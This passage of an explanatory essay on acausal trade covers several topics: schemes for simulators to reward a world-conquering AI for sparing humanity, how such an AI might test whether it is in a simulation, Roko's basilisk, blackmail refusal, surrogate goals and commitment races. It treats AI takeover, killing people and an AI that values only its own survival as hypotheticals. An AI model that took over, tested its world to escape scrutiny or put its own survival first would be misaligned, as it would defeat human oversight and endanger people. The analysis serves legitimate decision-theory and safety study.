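Matolcsi would reduce the ten-planet reward in proportion to the number of people the AI killed while taking over, but would still give it two planets if it left some people alive and free. Soares doubts that humans could explain what they want to such an AI. This is a smaller problem here than in a bargain over half the universe, because leaving people alone is a simple request and the AI only has to predict what would please the simulators.

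### How large the reward must be

Suppose civilisations like ours succeed with chance *h*, and each success then runs *N* simulations in which an AI takes over. Take 100 civilisations, with *h* = 0.1 and *N* = 100. Ten succeed and run 1,000 simulations between them. In the other 90, a real AI takes over. So 1,090 AIs seem to have won, and 1,000 of them are in simulations. In general, an AI that seems to have won is in a simulation with probability

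*hN* / (*hN* + 1 − *h*)

which here is about 92%.

Now suppose the AI has linear values, meaning that it cares twice as much about two planets' worth of paperclips as about one. Sparing humanity loses it one planet if it is real and nothing of value if it isn't. Let *W* be the total number of planets that a successful civilisation pays out across all its simulations. If every AI complies, they gain 10*W* planets between them and lose 90, so complying pays when *W* is above 9. In general, the condition is

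*W* > (1 − *h*) / *h*

*N* cancels out. The AI has a 10% chance of being in a simulation if each successful civilisation runs one and gives it ten planets, and a 92% chance if each runs 100 and gives it a tenth of a planet in each. Complying is just worthwhile in both cases, because the smaller reward offsets the higher chance of being simulated. If each runs 100 simulations and gives the AI ten planets in each, as Matolcsi proposes, *W* is 1,000 and complying would be worthwhile even if only one civilisation in 1,000 succeeded.

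A causal AI and an updateless AI both reach this condition. The causal AI asks what its choice will cause if it is in a simulation, while the updateless AI asks which policy produces the most paperclips across all 100 civilisations. They agree because the simulators reward the same AI that makes the choice.

Matolcsi accepts that *N* makes no difference to an AI with linear values, but would still run many simulations because the first AI to take over may have other values. For example, it might care only about its own survival. In the simulations, Matolcsi would guarantee the AI's survival if it handed power to a successor that shares human values and also protects the old AI. It would have a 50% chance of surviving if it only spared humanity, and at most 25% if it harmed people. Suppose the AI is certain to survive if it is real. With 100 simulations per success, its overall chance of survival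 is 54% if it spares humanity and 31% if it harms people. With one simulation per success, the chances are 95% and 92.5%, so it has much less reason to spare humanity.

### Doubts about the 92%

The calculation treats the AI as equally likely to be any of the 1,090. If the universe is infinite, there are infinitely many AIs of both kinds, so they have to be weighted rather than counted, and there is no agreed way to do that. Matolcsi's fallback is to replace the computer simulations with physical planets surrounded by fake stars, since it is hard to see why an AI on such a planet should count for less than one on Earth.

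Another difficulty is that the AI has to estimate *h* and *N* from what it sees. If it is in a simulation, the simulators invented its sky, its history books and perhaps its physics, and these may be a poor guide to how many simulations anyone outside can run. So if the conclusion were true, the evidence for the 92% would be unreliable. Matolcsi argues from this that an AI which doesn't know how much computing power exists outside can't rule out a simulation on the grounds that it would take too much. That's correct, but it also leaves the AI with little basis for 92% or any other figure.

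The AI may also ignore the probability that it is in a simulation, whatever its value. *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* observes that people never change what they do because of simulation arguments, and that other intelligences may be the same. One theoretical design for an AI can't represent a computer as powerful as itself, so it couldn't conceive of most possible simulators. An earlier post on the same blog suggests that an AI's makers, who believe they live in the real world, might program it to assume the same. Matolcsi thinks an AI that dismissed the whole subject would probably be too limited to take over the world, but admits that many politically shrewd people would never take such an argument seriously.

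### Whether the successful civilisation would pay

Causal reasoning may be enough for the AI but not for the simulators. A civilisation that can run the simulations has already succeeded, and nothing it gives will reach the places where others failed. It has a reason to give anything only if it considers how its policy would have turned out elsewhere, as an updateless agent does, or if it wants to keep an old promise.

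Wei Dai, commenting on Matolcsi's post, doubted that the promise would have any effect, because people today can't bind their distant descendants. A child might vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, but the adult would ignore the vow. Matolcsi replied that the adult probably would keep a vow to spend one hundred-millionth of the fortune on action figures, which is closer to what the scheme requires. Dai answered that small fractions matter little to us because we soon run out of good uses for money, but that people in the far future might value the last planet as much as the first.

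The AI doesn't need to be sure that a successful civilisation will go through with the scheme. If it thinks the chance is even, *W* has to be above 18 instead of 9. Only a few people would have to contribute, so Matolcsi's position seems stronger unless the future is very uniform. But the contributors have to give up more planets than they save. With *h* = 0.1 there are nine failures for each success, so the successful civilisations must give up more than nine planets, on average, for every nine they save. Matolcsi admits that this is a bad deal for someone who wants only to maximise total welfare, and expects the contributors to be people who particularly don't want their friends and their friends' children to be killed.

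### How rare success might be

Soares grants that the trade might work in principle, but thinks *h* could be so small that nobody would have enough to offer. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, chance events split history into branches, so humanity may succeed in some branches and fail in others. You can be 20% confident of success without believing that 20% of branches succeed, because you might be unsure whether the problem is easy or hard even though nearly every branch will turn out the same way. If success would take 75 even-odds coincidences, *h* is 2⁻⁷⁵, and Soares roughly calculates that the survivors would struggle to get the rest of us a single star in exchange for all the matter they own.

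Matolcsi thinks this figure is far too low because history is chaotic. A war might stop the production of computer chips, for example, and give people more time. Another participant in the discussion used Soares's own career to argue for a lower bound on *h*. Soares presumably works on AI safety because he thinks he can make an AI takeover less likely. Suppose his existence lowers the chance by just one in ten billion. Whether he was born depended on tiny quantum events, so a few of those can change the chance by that much, which is vastly more than 2⁻⁷⁵.

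The argument is persuasive, and Soares accepted much of it. He agreed that 75 coincidences would very likely be enough if you could choose them from 50 years ago, and said he had meant the figure to apply most clearly to people who can already hear the AI's factories approaching. He still thinks there may be almost no survivors whose history split from ours recently enough for them to care about us, and that the more numerous survivors from earlier splits have many other doomed populations to think about.

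The formula already accounts for part of this, because (1 − *h*)/*h* is the number of failures for each success. The relevant success rate is the one among all civilisations willing to give up resources for each other, which could be much higher than the rate from today's position.

By sparing humanity, the AI might also lose more than one planet. The fastest way to colonise space may be to turn the whole Earth into a factory, and each year of delay puts more galaxies out of reach. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that about one part in five billion of the reachable universe is lost each year, and allows for up to one part in a hundred million in case rival aliens are expanding towards us. With *h* = 0.1, the total reward for a year's delay would have to be nine times that higher figure, or roughly one ten-millionth of the universe. With *h* at one in a billion, it would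 have to be ten universes. Matolcsi agrees that the trade becomes difficult at about that point.

### Which AI to simulate

Soares next objects that the survivors wouldn't know what had killed everyone else. Perhaps 1% of branches survive, 1% end up full of paperclips, 1% full of giant gold obelisks, and so on. To trade with the AI that killed us, the survivors would have to guess what it wanted.

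He compares this to a chamber of gas that was once squeezed into one corner. Almost none of the plausible arrangements you could invent for the gas as it is now would return to the corner if you ran time backwards. In the same way, the survivors could easily invent a plausible civilisation with a plausible AI, but hardly any of their inventions would be ones that physics often produces. If only one in 2ᵐ of them is, the survivors would have to simulate about 2ᵐ AIs for every real one they wanted to reach, and they can't give ten planets to each. An AI that understood this would be almost certain that it was real.

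Matolcsi replies that the simulated AI doesn't have to resemble the real one. For example, there might be only two AIs, a paperclip maker in a simulation and a corkscrew maker in the real world, and each knows that one of them is simulated but not which. If giving up a planet earns the simulated one ten real planets, both should give one up, even though the simulators never considered an AI that makes corkscrews.

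The real AI also can't tell which details of its world are typical. Suppose half of all civilisations succeed and each success runs two simulations, so a new AI starts out two-thirds confident that it is in a simulation. It then learns the strength of gravity on its planet, the number of eyes its makers have and the name of the person who built it. Each fact is equally surprising whether the AI is real or simulated, so its confidence should stay at two-thirds.

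The dispute turned to how an ideal reasoner would compare explanations, since it prefers the one that takes the least information to state. To say that you are in a simulation, you have to describe the universe and also specify which simulation you are in. Matolcsi answered that you have to specify which planet you are on in either case. Soares replied that there are far more possible simulations than real planets, so specifying a simulation takes more information. Neither convinced the other, and they discussed settling it with a $100 bet and a panel of judges.

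Matolcsi's reply works if the AI knows no more than the simulators about what real histories look like. Soares's argument requires the AI to be confident that its own past is one of the rare orderly ones, even though it can't rerun the universe to check. He argues that an orderly past is by far the simplest explanation of what the AI sees, but admits that this step feels like a hack. A new AI seems unlikely to judge such things better than a civilisation with a galaxy full of computers, which favours Matolcsi.

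### Partners that never existed

Both sides have so far assumed that some human civilisation succeeds somewhere. Suppose the problem is too hard, for mathematical reasons, for any civilisation like ours to solve. Then no branch succeeds, so no human simulators exist to reward the AI.

One participant argued that the AI might trade anyway, just as an agent might pay in counterfactual mugging, with a mathematical fact in place of the coin. If the AI would have given humanity a 15% chance of success before working out the answer, it could use that chance, rather than 2⁻⁷⁵, to trade with the humans who would have existed if humanity had succeeded. The exchange rate would be 0.85/0.15, or about six planets for one.

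This requires an AI that is updateless about what it calculates as well as what it observes. The agent that simulates its Newcomb predictor shows how hard that is to arrange. Soares adds that an AI willing to deal with people who don't exist would receive many more offers, and ours would have to compete with them. A causal AI wouldn't consider any of these offers. If it worked out that humans never succeed, it would conclude that it wasn't in a human simulation and would do as it liked.

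### Insurance between civilisations

Humanity could also try to share the risk with other civilisations. Each one that survives would look for members of the scheme that had died out, check that they would have paid if they had survived, and then pay the AIs that replaced them to spare some of their people. Soares works through an example. Suppose each survivor contributes a millionth of its resources, one member in a thousand survives, and distance, fees and competition use up all but a thousandth of the payment. Then

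10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻¹²

so a trillionth of the universe goes to each civilisation that fails. That sounds tiny, but it would come to about a trillion star systems.

Soares gives three reasons to expect much less. First, the failures may be closely linked, because civilisations at our level of competence might all find the problem too hard, and insurance works poorly when every house is on the same flood plain. Second, other AIs would also be making offers, perhaps two planets of paperclips in their own universe for one planet of staples in ours. Third, the aliens who bargained on our behalf might not ask for what we would have chosen. They might give every person complete freedom and a budget of wishes, which many people wouldn't survive.

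The link between failures is the most serious of these problems, since finding more members can't fix it. Soares thinks that if anyone rescues us, it will more likely be nearby aliens who buy stored records of human minds from the AI, out of kindness or for reasons of their own.

### Whether the AI could tell

Soares expects a superintelligence to recognise the real world when it gets there. Reality contains far more computing power than any simulation inside it, and a complete explanation of how the AI came to exist. The AI could also test its world by factoring very large numbers, or by making brilliant trades on the stock market and checking whether the market reacts as it would if millions of human brains were driving it.

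These are good reasons to think that people today couldn't fool such an AI with a simulation of their own. They are weaker against a civilisation that owns galaxies, which would have enough computing power and could also tamper with the AI's sensors or thoughts. The scheme also discourages even an AI in the real world from testing whether it is simulated, because an AI that starts running experiments before it has rewritten itself forfeits the ten planets.

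The AI could respond by running its own simulations. One commenter on Matolcsi's post pointed out that if AIs win far more often than humans do, they can run far more simulations, and could use them to reassure their younger selves that killing everyone is safe. Suppose humans win 10% of the time and then run 100 simulations, while AIs win 90% of the time and then run 1,000. A young AI is then only about 1% likely to be in a human simulation.

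That doesn't change the decision of an AI with linear values. It compares the planets that humans would give it with the planet it would lose, and its own simulations don't affect either. To outbid the humans, it would have to reward its younger copies for killing people, using planets from its own universe. An AI that only wants to survive is harder to influence, because it could conquer everything and then grant long lives to a vast number of simulated copies of itself. Matolcsi doesn't know whether such an AI would still hand over power, but thinks it would probably still spare the Earth, because it would give up so little by doing so.

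Simulators with different aims are a bigger problem. Soares asks why they would reward kindness to humans instead of, say, skill at making paperclips, or a universe full of corkscrews. This is the beetle lover's objection again. With *h* = 0.1, the total reward for sparing humanity has to exceed the total reward for not sparing it by more than nine planets. Matolcsi thinks descendants of people like us are the most obvious candidates to simulate this moment in history. That seems reasonable, but the AI might reach a different judgement about who would be interested.

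### Simulations of our own time

Tom Davidson's *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* argues for the broader claim in its title. Our civilisation seems almost able to make binding deals with distant agents, so a simulation of it would show who ends up in power, what they value and whether they want to trade. Even if someone ran the simulation for entertainment or historical research, they could sell this information to neighbours who do trade acausally.

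One commenter objected that every known decision theory has serious flaws, so nobody can yet be confident that acausal trade happens. The simulators might also follow a theory that rules it out, or we might have nothing they want. The reply was that you don't have to solve ethics to know that murder is wrong, and that several leading theories seem to allow some form of trade. Even a causal reasoner can trade with a simulator. The commenter answered that nobody thought updatelessness was worth studying for the first half-century of decision theory, so the known theories may be a poor sample of the possible ones. This is a good reason to doubt the confident title, but the claim requires only some powerful agents to trade.

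Free-riding is also a problem. There may be too many civilisations to simulate them all, so a trader would have to simulate a sample and treat the rest according to the sample's average. Suppose a trader simulates 1,000 civilisations out of a billion similar ones, and rewards all billion in proportion to how many of the 1,000 cooperate. The chance that yours is in the sample is one in a million, and if it is, your choice changes the reward by a thousandth. If the others choose independently of you, your *D* is one in a billion, and you would do better to take the reward and contribute nothing. If everybody reasons like this, the trade collapses.

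A defender of the claim replied that if each civilisation simulates a million others, each is also simulated by a million others on average. Each civilisation could then reward only those it had simulated and seen being generous to the ones they had simulated. With rewards tied to individual behaviour, *D* could be close to 1. This arrangement looks stable once it exists, but it isn't clear how civilisations that can't communicate would all come to adopt it. Even with an average of a million, an unusual civilisation might not be simulated by anyone, and it would then receive no reward for being generous.

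Simulations made for entertainment might be less useful to traders than Davidson assumes. Their makers might run an event ten times and keep the most dramatic result, which would be weak evidence of how civilisations usually turn out. Others might run their simulations only after traders had made the important deals.

If you take these arguments seriously, you might be in a simulation yourself, and the simulators might be judging your actions. Matolcsi thinks this is quite likely but can't find much to do about it. In his scheme, human simulators test an AI that takes over the world, and that AI can make a fair guess at what they would want from it. The rest of us can't make a similar guess. His best suggestion is to follow ordinary morality, perhaps with some extra kindness towards young AI systems, whose descendants might be running the simulation.

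## Telling offers from threats, and refusing threats

A simulator that can reward a copy of you can also hurt it. Similarly, the other islander can dig up tortoise nests as easily as guard them. Suppose they dig up the nests whenever they expect you not to prune. Pruning still protects the eggs, but you would now be better off if the other islander had never thought of you.

Offers and threats are both conditional policies, and the baseline for telling them apart is how you would have fared if the counterparty had never considered you. An offer leaves you better off than that baseline, while a threat leaves you worse off than it if you refuse. Guarding the eggs in return for pruning is an offer, because an islander who had never considered you would have left them to the rats. Digging up the nests if you refuse is a threat, because that islander would have had no reason to touch them.

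People can disagree about the baseline. Suppose the other islander can gather firewood on two beaches, and tortoises nest on one of them. The islander stays off the nesting beach if they expect you to prune, and otherwise gathers wood there and crushes some of the eggs. This is an offer if they would have used both beaches without ever thinking of you, and a threat if they would have kept to the other beach, where the wood is drier. They follow the same rule in both cases, so you couldn't tell which it is even if you predicted their behavior perfectly. Now suppose they started using the nesting beach years ago so that they would have something to give up to any islander who loved tortoises. They weren't thinking of you in particular, so it isn't clear whether the baseline should include that habit.

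The inequality doesn't distinguish offers from threats. If *b* is a harm of 100 that you avoid by complying, pruning still seems worthwhile with the other numbers from the running example. But that calculation treats *q* as fixed. A counterparty that threatens only when it expects to gain is less likely to threaten someone who would refuse, so your policy changes *q*.

### When a threat pays

Suppose the threatener gains *g* if you comply and pays *t* to carry out the threat if you don't. If *p* is the chance that you comply, it expects to gain *p* × *g* and lose (1 − *p*) × *t*, so the threat pays if

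*p* > *t* / (*g* + *t*)

With *g* = 10 and *t* = 1, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%, so a threatener that is more than 91% confident you will refuse has no reason to threaten you. Soares and Fallenstein's blackmailer, who demands $100 million and would lose $150 million by releasing his virus, needs at least a 60% chance of payment.

The formula assumes that you wouldn't do what the threatener wants without the threat. If there was already a 30% chance that you would prune, and the threat raises it to 35%, the threatener gains only 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 on average. It also loses 0.65 on average, because it has to carry out the threat 65% of the time, so it does better by not making the threat.

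Threats are harder to deter when carrying them out takes few resources. If *t* is 0.01 instead of 1, the threshold falls to about 0.1%, and you are safe only if the threatener is 99.9% sure you will refuse. Few people are that predictable, and a superintelligence with a galaxy of computers could hurt a simulated person using almost none of its resources.

### Threats you can't check

So far the threatener always carries out its threat when you refuse. But you will never find out what happened on the other island, so it could frighten you and then save itself the trouble. Let *v* be the chance that you comply with a threatener that means it, and *w* the chance that you comply with one that is bluffing. Meaning it pays better than bluffing only if

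(*v* − *w*) × *g* > (1 − *v*) × *t*

If you can't tell a sincere threat from a bluff, *v* equals *w* and the left side is zero, so the threatener never does better by meaning the threat than by bluffing. This gives you much less reason to be afraid.

A little skill at telling real threats from empty ones is enough to change the result. With *g* = 10, *t* = 1 and *v* = 0.5, carrying out threats is worthwhile for the threatener once *w* is below 0.45. So the verification that makes offers more reliable also makes threats more dangerous, because a threatener has a reason to carry out threats only if you can recognise real ones.

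The usual counter-argument is that a threatener may commit itself in advance. *Roko's basilisk*, a wiki article on the episode described below, points out that an agent that can commit to keeping a promise can also commit to carrying out a threat, even if doing so leaves it worse off. An updateless agent might do this without any special mechanism.

Binding removes a threatener's temptation to save *t* after you refuse, but it doesn't help you tell a bound threatener from one that only wants you to think it is bound. The argument is stronger if you have general reasons to think most agents of a certain kind bind themselves this way. Your fear would then be reasonable, although each of those agents would still do better by bluffing while the others bind themselves.

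### Roko's basilisk

The best-known acausal threat is Roko's basilisk, named after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance. In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko imagined a superintelligent AI built to pursue what humanity would want on reflection. Such an AI would want people to have created it as soon as possible, so Roko suggested that it might have committed itself to punish anyone who knew about threats to humanity's survival but didn't give all their spare income to reducing them. It would pay particular attention to people who had thought about this argument, because they could better predict what it would do. Roko offered this as a reason not to build such an AI, though some later accounts took the post as support for building one.

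*Roko's basilisk* explains the structure with two agents, Alice and Bob. Bob will exist after Alice and will treat her well if she left him a lot of money and badly if she didn't. If Alice knows Bob's source code, his policy puts pressure on her before he exists. A causal reasoner in Bob's position wouldn't bother to reward or punish her, because nothing he does can change what she already did.

Other users promptly rejected the argument, as *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* points out. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, deleted the post and banned discussion of it for several years. The ban made the post famous, and outsiders took it as evidence that the site's users believed the argument. Yudkowsky later said he had never thought Roko was right, but had worried that some variant might work and saw no benefit to anyone in reading about it.

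In 2014, Yudkowsky explained on Reddit why the threat fails. An AI gains nothing by punishing people for what they have already done, but he didn't think this settled the matter, because the theories that allow cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma also cast doubt on this argument. His main point was that the AI would much rather have you believe in the punishment than spend resources on it. To be confident that it wasn't bluffing, you would need the kind of detailed knowledge that two AI systems might have of each other. He said that nobody on Earth, including him, had this knowledge, even if they were trying to get themselves blackmailed. He also saw no reason to try, since it would only give a blackmailer a reason to carry out the threat.

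This is a strong argument, because *v* and *w* are about equal for people. Yudkowsky also said there were other obstacles, which he did not disclose in case someone got around the ones he had described.

### Attempts to revive it

*Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a more recent LessWrong post, replaces Roko's benevolent AI with any future AI that wants to exist. It argues that rival threats don't cancel out here, because an AI is more likely to want people to have built it than to want the opposite. It also claims that you don't need a detailed model of the AI, because the decision to punish depends only on a short argument that a person can fully understand.

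But an AI can understand the same argument and still decide to save its resources. The post concedes that, on an evidential view, the AI could work through the argument in a sealed-off part of its mind and ignore the conclusion. It adds that, if decisions follow from shared logic, the human was wrong to find the argument sound if the AI can discard it. This second point supports Yudkowsky, because the human can't tell whether the AI would discard the argument.

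The post also reports two objections from earlier discussion. The first is that many possible AIs would be competing for influence over the people who might build them. Helping one makes you a target for the others, so you can't make an informed decision to obey any of them. The post replies that agents so good at coordinating would settle this among themselves. They might, but you would need to know what they had agreed. The second objection is that a capable agent has reason to change itself so that it honours acausal deals, but only deals that begin after the change. The basilisk would have to honour a deal that began before it existed.

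Finally, *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* argues that the punishment is so terrible that even a 0.1% chance of it should make you comply. A commenter replies that the suffering has to be likely enough, as well as bad enough, to outweigh everything else. That is correct, and ignoring probability would leave you open to Pascal's mugging. The commenter also suggests writing out a program that concludes it is being blackmailed from another world, and checking each step. The steps to check include whether the program is rational to believe that the other world exists, and to give it so much weight among all the others. This is a better test than asking how frightening the threat is. Anyone who finds the subject distressing can leave it to decision theorists.

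An older thread, *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, presents a version of the argument that tries not to rely on blackmail. In it, you ask yourself whether to create simulations of people asking this same question, who will suffer if they answer no. Perhaps one person in 10,000 ever asks it in an ordinary world, while almost everybody does in a world full of such simulations. Your asking it therefore seems to favour the simulation-filled world by 10,000 to 1.

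The person who posted this noticed that any theory in which most observers share your exact thoughts gets the same advantage. One such theory is that the world is full of simulations that reward people for answering no. The factor of 10,000 gives you no reason to prefer one of these theories to another, so you can't use it to decide how to answer.

### The case for never giving in

*Roko's basilisk* recommends credibly committing never to give in to blackmail. This makes threats less likely, just as a reputation for keeping agreements attracts trading partners. Yudkowsky took the same view in his angry 2010 reply to Roko, saying there was an obvious equilibrium in which you accept all positive acausal trades and ignore all blackmail. He hoped for a formal proof, but the wiki article says nobody has yet worked out how to define an equilibrium free of blackmail.

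The rule works against threateners that respond to your policy, but some might not. Suppose 5% of possible islanders would dig up your nests if you refused to prune, but make the threat only if they expect you to give in. Another 0.1% would dig up the nests of anyone who doesn't prune, whatever they expect. Say that losing your nests is a loss of 100 and pruning is a loss of 1. If you always refuse, the first group leaves you alone and you lose an average of 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 to the second. If you always prune, you lose an average of 0.051 × 1 = 0.051. Giving in looks better unless the first group is more than 99 times as common as the second.

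But these figures assume that the demand stays small. An islander who knows that you will pay anything to prevent a loss of 100 can ask for almost 100. With demands that large, your average loss from giving in to the first group alone would be about 0.05 × 100 = 5, compared with 0.1 for refusing. You could agree to pay only small demands, but a reputation for paying may attract more threateners. If the first group grew from 5% to 10%, your average loss from paying would rise to 0.101, slightly more than the 0.1 for refusing.

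Ideally, you would refuse threateners that respond to your policy and protect yourself from the others as you would from a storm. But if you give in to those that ignore your policy, a calculating threatener has a reason to become one of them before it considers what you will do. This leads to a race to commit first.

### Mistaken predictions

A threatener might also wrongly predict that you will give in. Suppose it threatens everyone it expects to comply, and its predictions are 99% accurate. If you refuse, it threatens you by mistake 1% of the time, and you lose 0.01 × 100 = 1 on average. If you comply, it threatens you 99% of the time, and you lose 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 on average. So when the demand is this small, 99% accuracy isn't quite enough to make refusal the better policy.

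The result depends on how many others refuse. Suppose a less accurate predictor, right 90% of the time, operates in a region where 95% of people refuse. Out of 1,000 people, it predicts that 140 will comply, and 45 of them would. That is about 32%, far above the 9% threshold, so it threatens all 140. If 99% of people refuse, it predicts that 108 will comply, and only 9 of them would. That is about 8%, so threatening them is no longer worthwhile. Widespread refusal protects people even from bad predictors, but you can't bring it about alone, except to the extent that others decide as you do.

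### Demands that are merely unfair

A rule against giving in to threats also needs a standard of fairness. In the ultimatum game, two people can share $10 only if they agree on a split. Suppose the other player insists on $6 and you think $5 each is fair. That demand could be a threat or an honest disagreement about what is fair.

Yudkowsky proposes that you accept the other player's demand for $6 with a probability slightly below 5/6, without having to decide whether they are greedy or sincere. They then expect slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, so they gain nothing by insisting on $6. If they insist on $9, you accept slightly less than 5/9 of the time, and they again expect just under $5.

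Under this policy, when the other player demands $6, you expect $4 × 5/6, or about $3.33, instead of the $4 you would get by agreeing. Two players with honest but different ideas of fairness will end up with nothing about one time in six. These losses are reasonable if the policy discourages unfair demands, which it does only if the other player takes it into account.

### Why capable agents may not all refuse

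In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that a policy of making fair demands and resisting unfair ones solves the whole problem only if virtually everyone adopts it. He doubts that all highly capable agents will reason their way to it, because even agents with the same decision theory can differ in how they model a problem, what evidence they notice and which shortcuts they take. The best way to bargain also depends on whom you bargain with, so agents with different histories may learn different methods.

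You might instead expect the other side to predict your policy and respond sensibly to it. DiGiovanni points out that you have decided not to respond to theirs, because you don't want them to exploit you, and they can reason the same way. The two of you are then playing Chicken, in which each player can dare or swerve. A threatener dares by committing to carry out the threat, and a victim dares by committing to refuse. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use these payoffs, with the first player's listed first:

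| | Other dares | Other swerves |
|---|---|---|
| You dare | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| You swerve | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

If you think the other player will swerve with probability *x*, you expect 14*x* − 9 from daring and 2*x* + 1 from swerving. Daring is better if *x* is above 5/6, or about 83%. If two players are each 85% sure that the other will swerve, both will make the sensible choice given their beliefs, which is to dare, and both will get −9.

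They can't necessarily fix this by learning more. In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni imagines that Alice and Bob each submit a program to bargain for them. Bob could read Alice's program before choosing his own. But Alice has a reason to make her program demand more from anyone who looked first, since people who look are probably willing to adjust. Bob could instead submit a program that lowers its demands whenever their demands clash, but Alice then has a reason to demand more from programs like that. Depending on what he believes about Alice, Bob may prefer to risk a clash.

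Yudkowsky suggests a way to soften such clashes. Each side starts from the outcome it considers fair, say 100 for each, and then lists other outcomes it would accept. These are worse for both sides but worst for itself, such as 98 for itself and 99 for the other. Each side extends its list until the same outcome is on both. Neither side gains by starting with a larger demand. DiGiovanni replies that a side that expects the other to back down anyway might refuse to take part, because it may worry that a milder clash would encourage the other to stand firm.

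He still expects capable agents to mostly avoid disastrous conflicts, and thinks extreme demands will be unusual because fewer agents accept them. His argument is a convincing reply to anyone who is certain that refusal will stop all threats, but it doesn't show that you should give in.

### Limiting the damage

If refusal sometimes fails, you can try to make the failures less harmful by adopting a surrogate goal, an extra goal you take on so that threateners will aim at it instead of something you already care about. Baumann discussed the idea in a 2017 essay, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*.

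Suppose you come to care about a heap of white pebbles on the tortoise beach, and you give in to threats against the pebbles exactly as often as you would to threats against the nests. Scattering pebbles takes less effort than digging up nests, so the other islander threatens the pebbles. If you comply, you are no worse off than if you had complied with a threat against the nests. If you refuse, they scatter the pebbles and the eggs survive.

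*CLR's safe Pareto improvements research agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) explains that this leaves both sides' bargaining power almost unchanged. The threatener may demand slightly more, because carrying out its threat would now hurt it less. If *t* falls from 1 to 0.9, for example, the threshold for threatening you falls from 9.1% to 8.3%. The surrogate also has to be believable. If the other islander suspects that you don't care about the pebbles, they will go back to threatening the nests.

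A surrogate goal is roughly an example of a safe Pareto improvement, an idea that Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced in 2022. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they would have used. The agents don't have to agree on which outcome is fair, or on what would have happened without the change.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld show how this works in Chicken. In their version, the second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. Ordinarily the second player would never do this, because swerving is always better for them. But suppose the players can make binding agreements and pay each other. Before the game, they agree that each will write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and that what they write will determine what they do:

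- If only one player writes "dare", the second player concedes, and the first pays over enough to leave the darer with 5 and the other with 3.
- If both write "swerve", the second player concedes and they split the 8 equally.
- If both write "dare", they really clash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve. Each expects 5/12 × (−9) + 7/12 × 3 = −2.

The new payoffs are:

| | Other writes "dare" | Other writes "swerve" |
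|---|---|---|
| You write "dare" | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| You write "swerve" | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

Each payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. Writing "dare" is still better only if you think the other player is more than 5/6 likely to write "swerve". The two overconfident players will therefore both write "dare", but their expected payoff is now −2 each instead of −9. No other outcome is worse for either player than in the original game.

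Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that such improvements are much more common in randomly generated games when players can pay each other. If the players can also sell an outsider a contract that pays according to what they write, an improvement exists in almost every game where one side's gain isn't always the other's loss.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) uses renegotiation instead. Each side's program starts with its usual plan. If those plans would lead to a conflict and both sides renegotiate, each program proposes an outcome that is better for both, and they accept it if their proposals match. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AIs that would fight for control, and one would set off a doomsday device. After renegotiating, they might still fight, but without the device. Under certain assumptions about what agents believe,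 this method can leave each side no worse off than if it had given in completely.

An agent may still refuse to take part, for the same reason DiGiovanni gives against Yudkowsky's proposal: if a clash would do less harm, the other side may demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects agents to join only when doing so doesn't encourage larger demands, but it hasn't settled how they would check. It also thinks surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitment.

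The islanders also can't sign an agreement, compare pieces of paper or pay each other. Your pebbles protect the nests only if the other islander can work out that you have adopted a surrogate goal and that you chose pebbles.

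## Deciding now or later

As with surrogate goals, when you decide can matter as well as what you decide. You could vow today to ignore the other islander for good, or bind yourself to particular terms, such as pruning for anyone who would guard the eggs at least every other week. You could also leave the question open until you understand it better.

Waiting sounds sensible, and it usually is. But an agent that waits may find that it has to adapt to one that didn't.

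### The race to commit first

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they are worried enough about their reputation. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do. For example, in Chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other, the first to throw away their steering wheel wins.

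Suppose you and the other islander can predict each other fairly well. An even bargain is worth 3 to each of you. Either of you could instead insist that the other does most of the work, which is worth 5 to the one who insists and 1 to the one who accepts. If you both insist, and have both vowed to wreck what the other cares about rather than accept less, you each get −9. Someone who finds out that the other has already committed will accept the bad bargain, because 1 is better than −9. So the choice of when to commit has these payoffs, with yours first:

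| | Other commits at once | Other learns first |
|---|---|---|
| You commit at once | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| You learn first | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

These are the same payoffs as in the last section, so deciding when to commit is itself a game of Chicken.

"First" here refers to the order in which each agent learns about the other and makes its own choices, not to clock time, which would mean little between two isolated islands. You can therefore end up second just by thinking. If you work out that the other islander would insist, you are in the same position as if they had told you, and your best response is to give way. This gives you a reason to commit before you have thought very much.

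The race can reward the less capable side. Suppose the other islander thinks for three minutes, decides to insist and never reconsiders. You spend a month working out exactly what they will do and conclude that you should accept, so they get 5 and you get 1. You lose for much the same reason as the agent that simulates its Newcomb predictor. Kokotajlo describes a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. If she could have bound herself to any threat, she would have had a lot of power over two much wiser people.

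But committing at once is better than learning first only while few islanders do it. If 5% commit at once, they average 4.3 and those who learn first average 2.9. If 25% do, they average 1.5 and the others 2.5. The two groups do equally well when one islander in six commits at once, and everyone then averages about 2.7, less than the 3 they would get if nobody did. Committing at once also works only against someone who can find out about your commitment. An islander with a pencil probably can't, so your vow won't make them more willing to give way.

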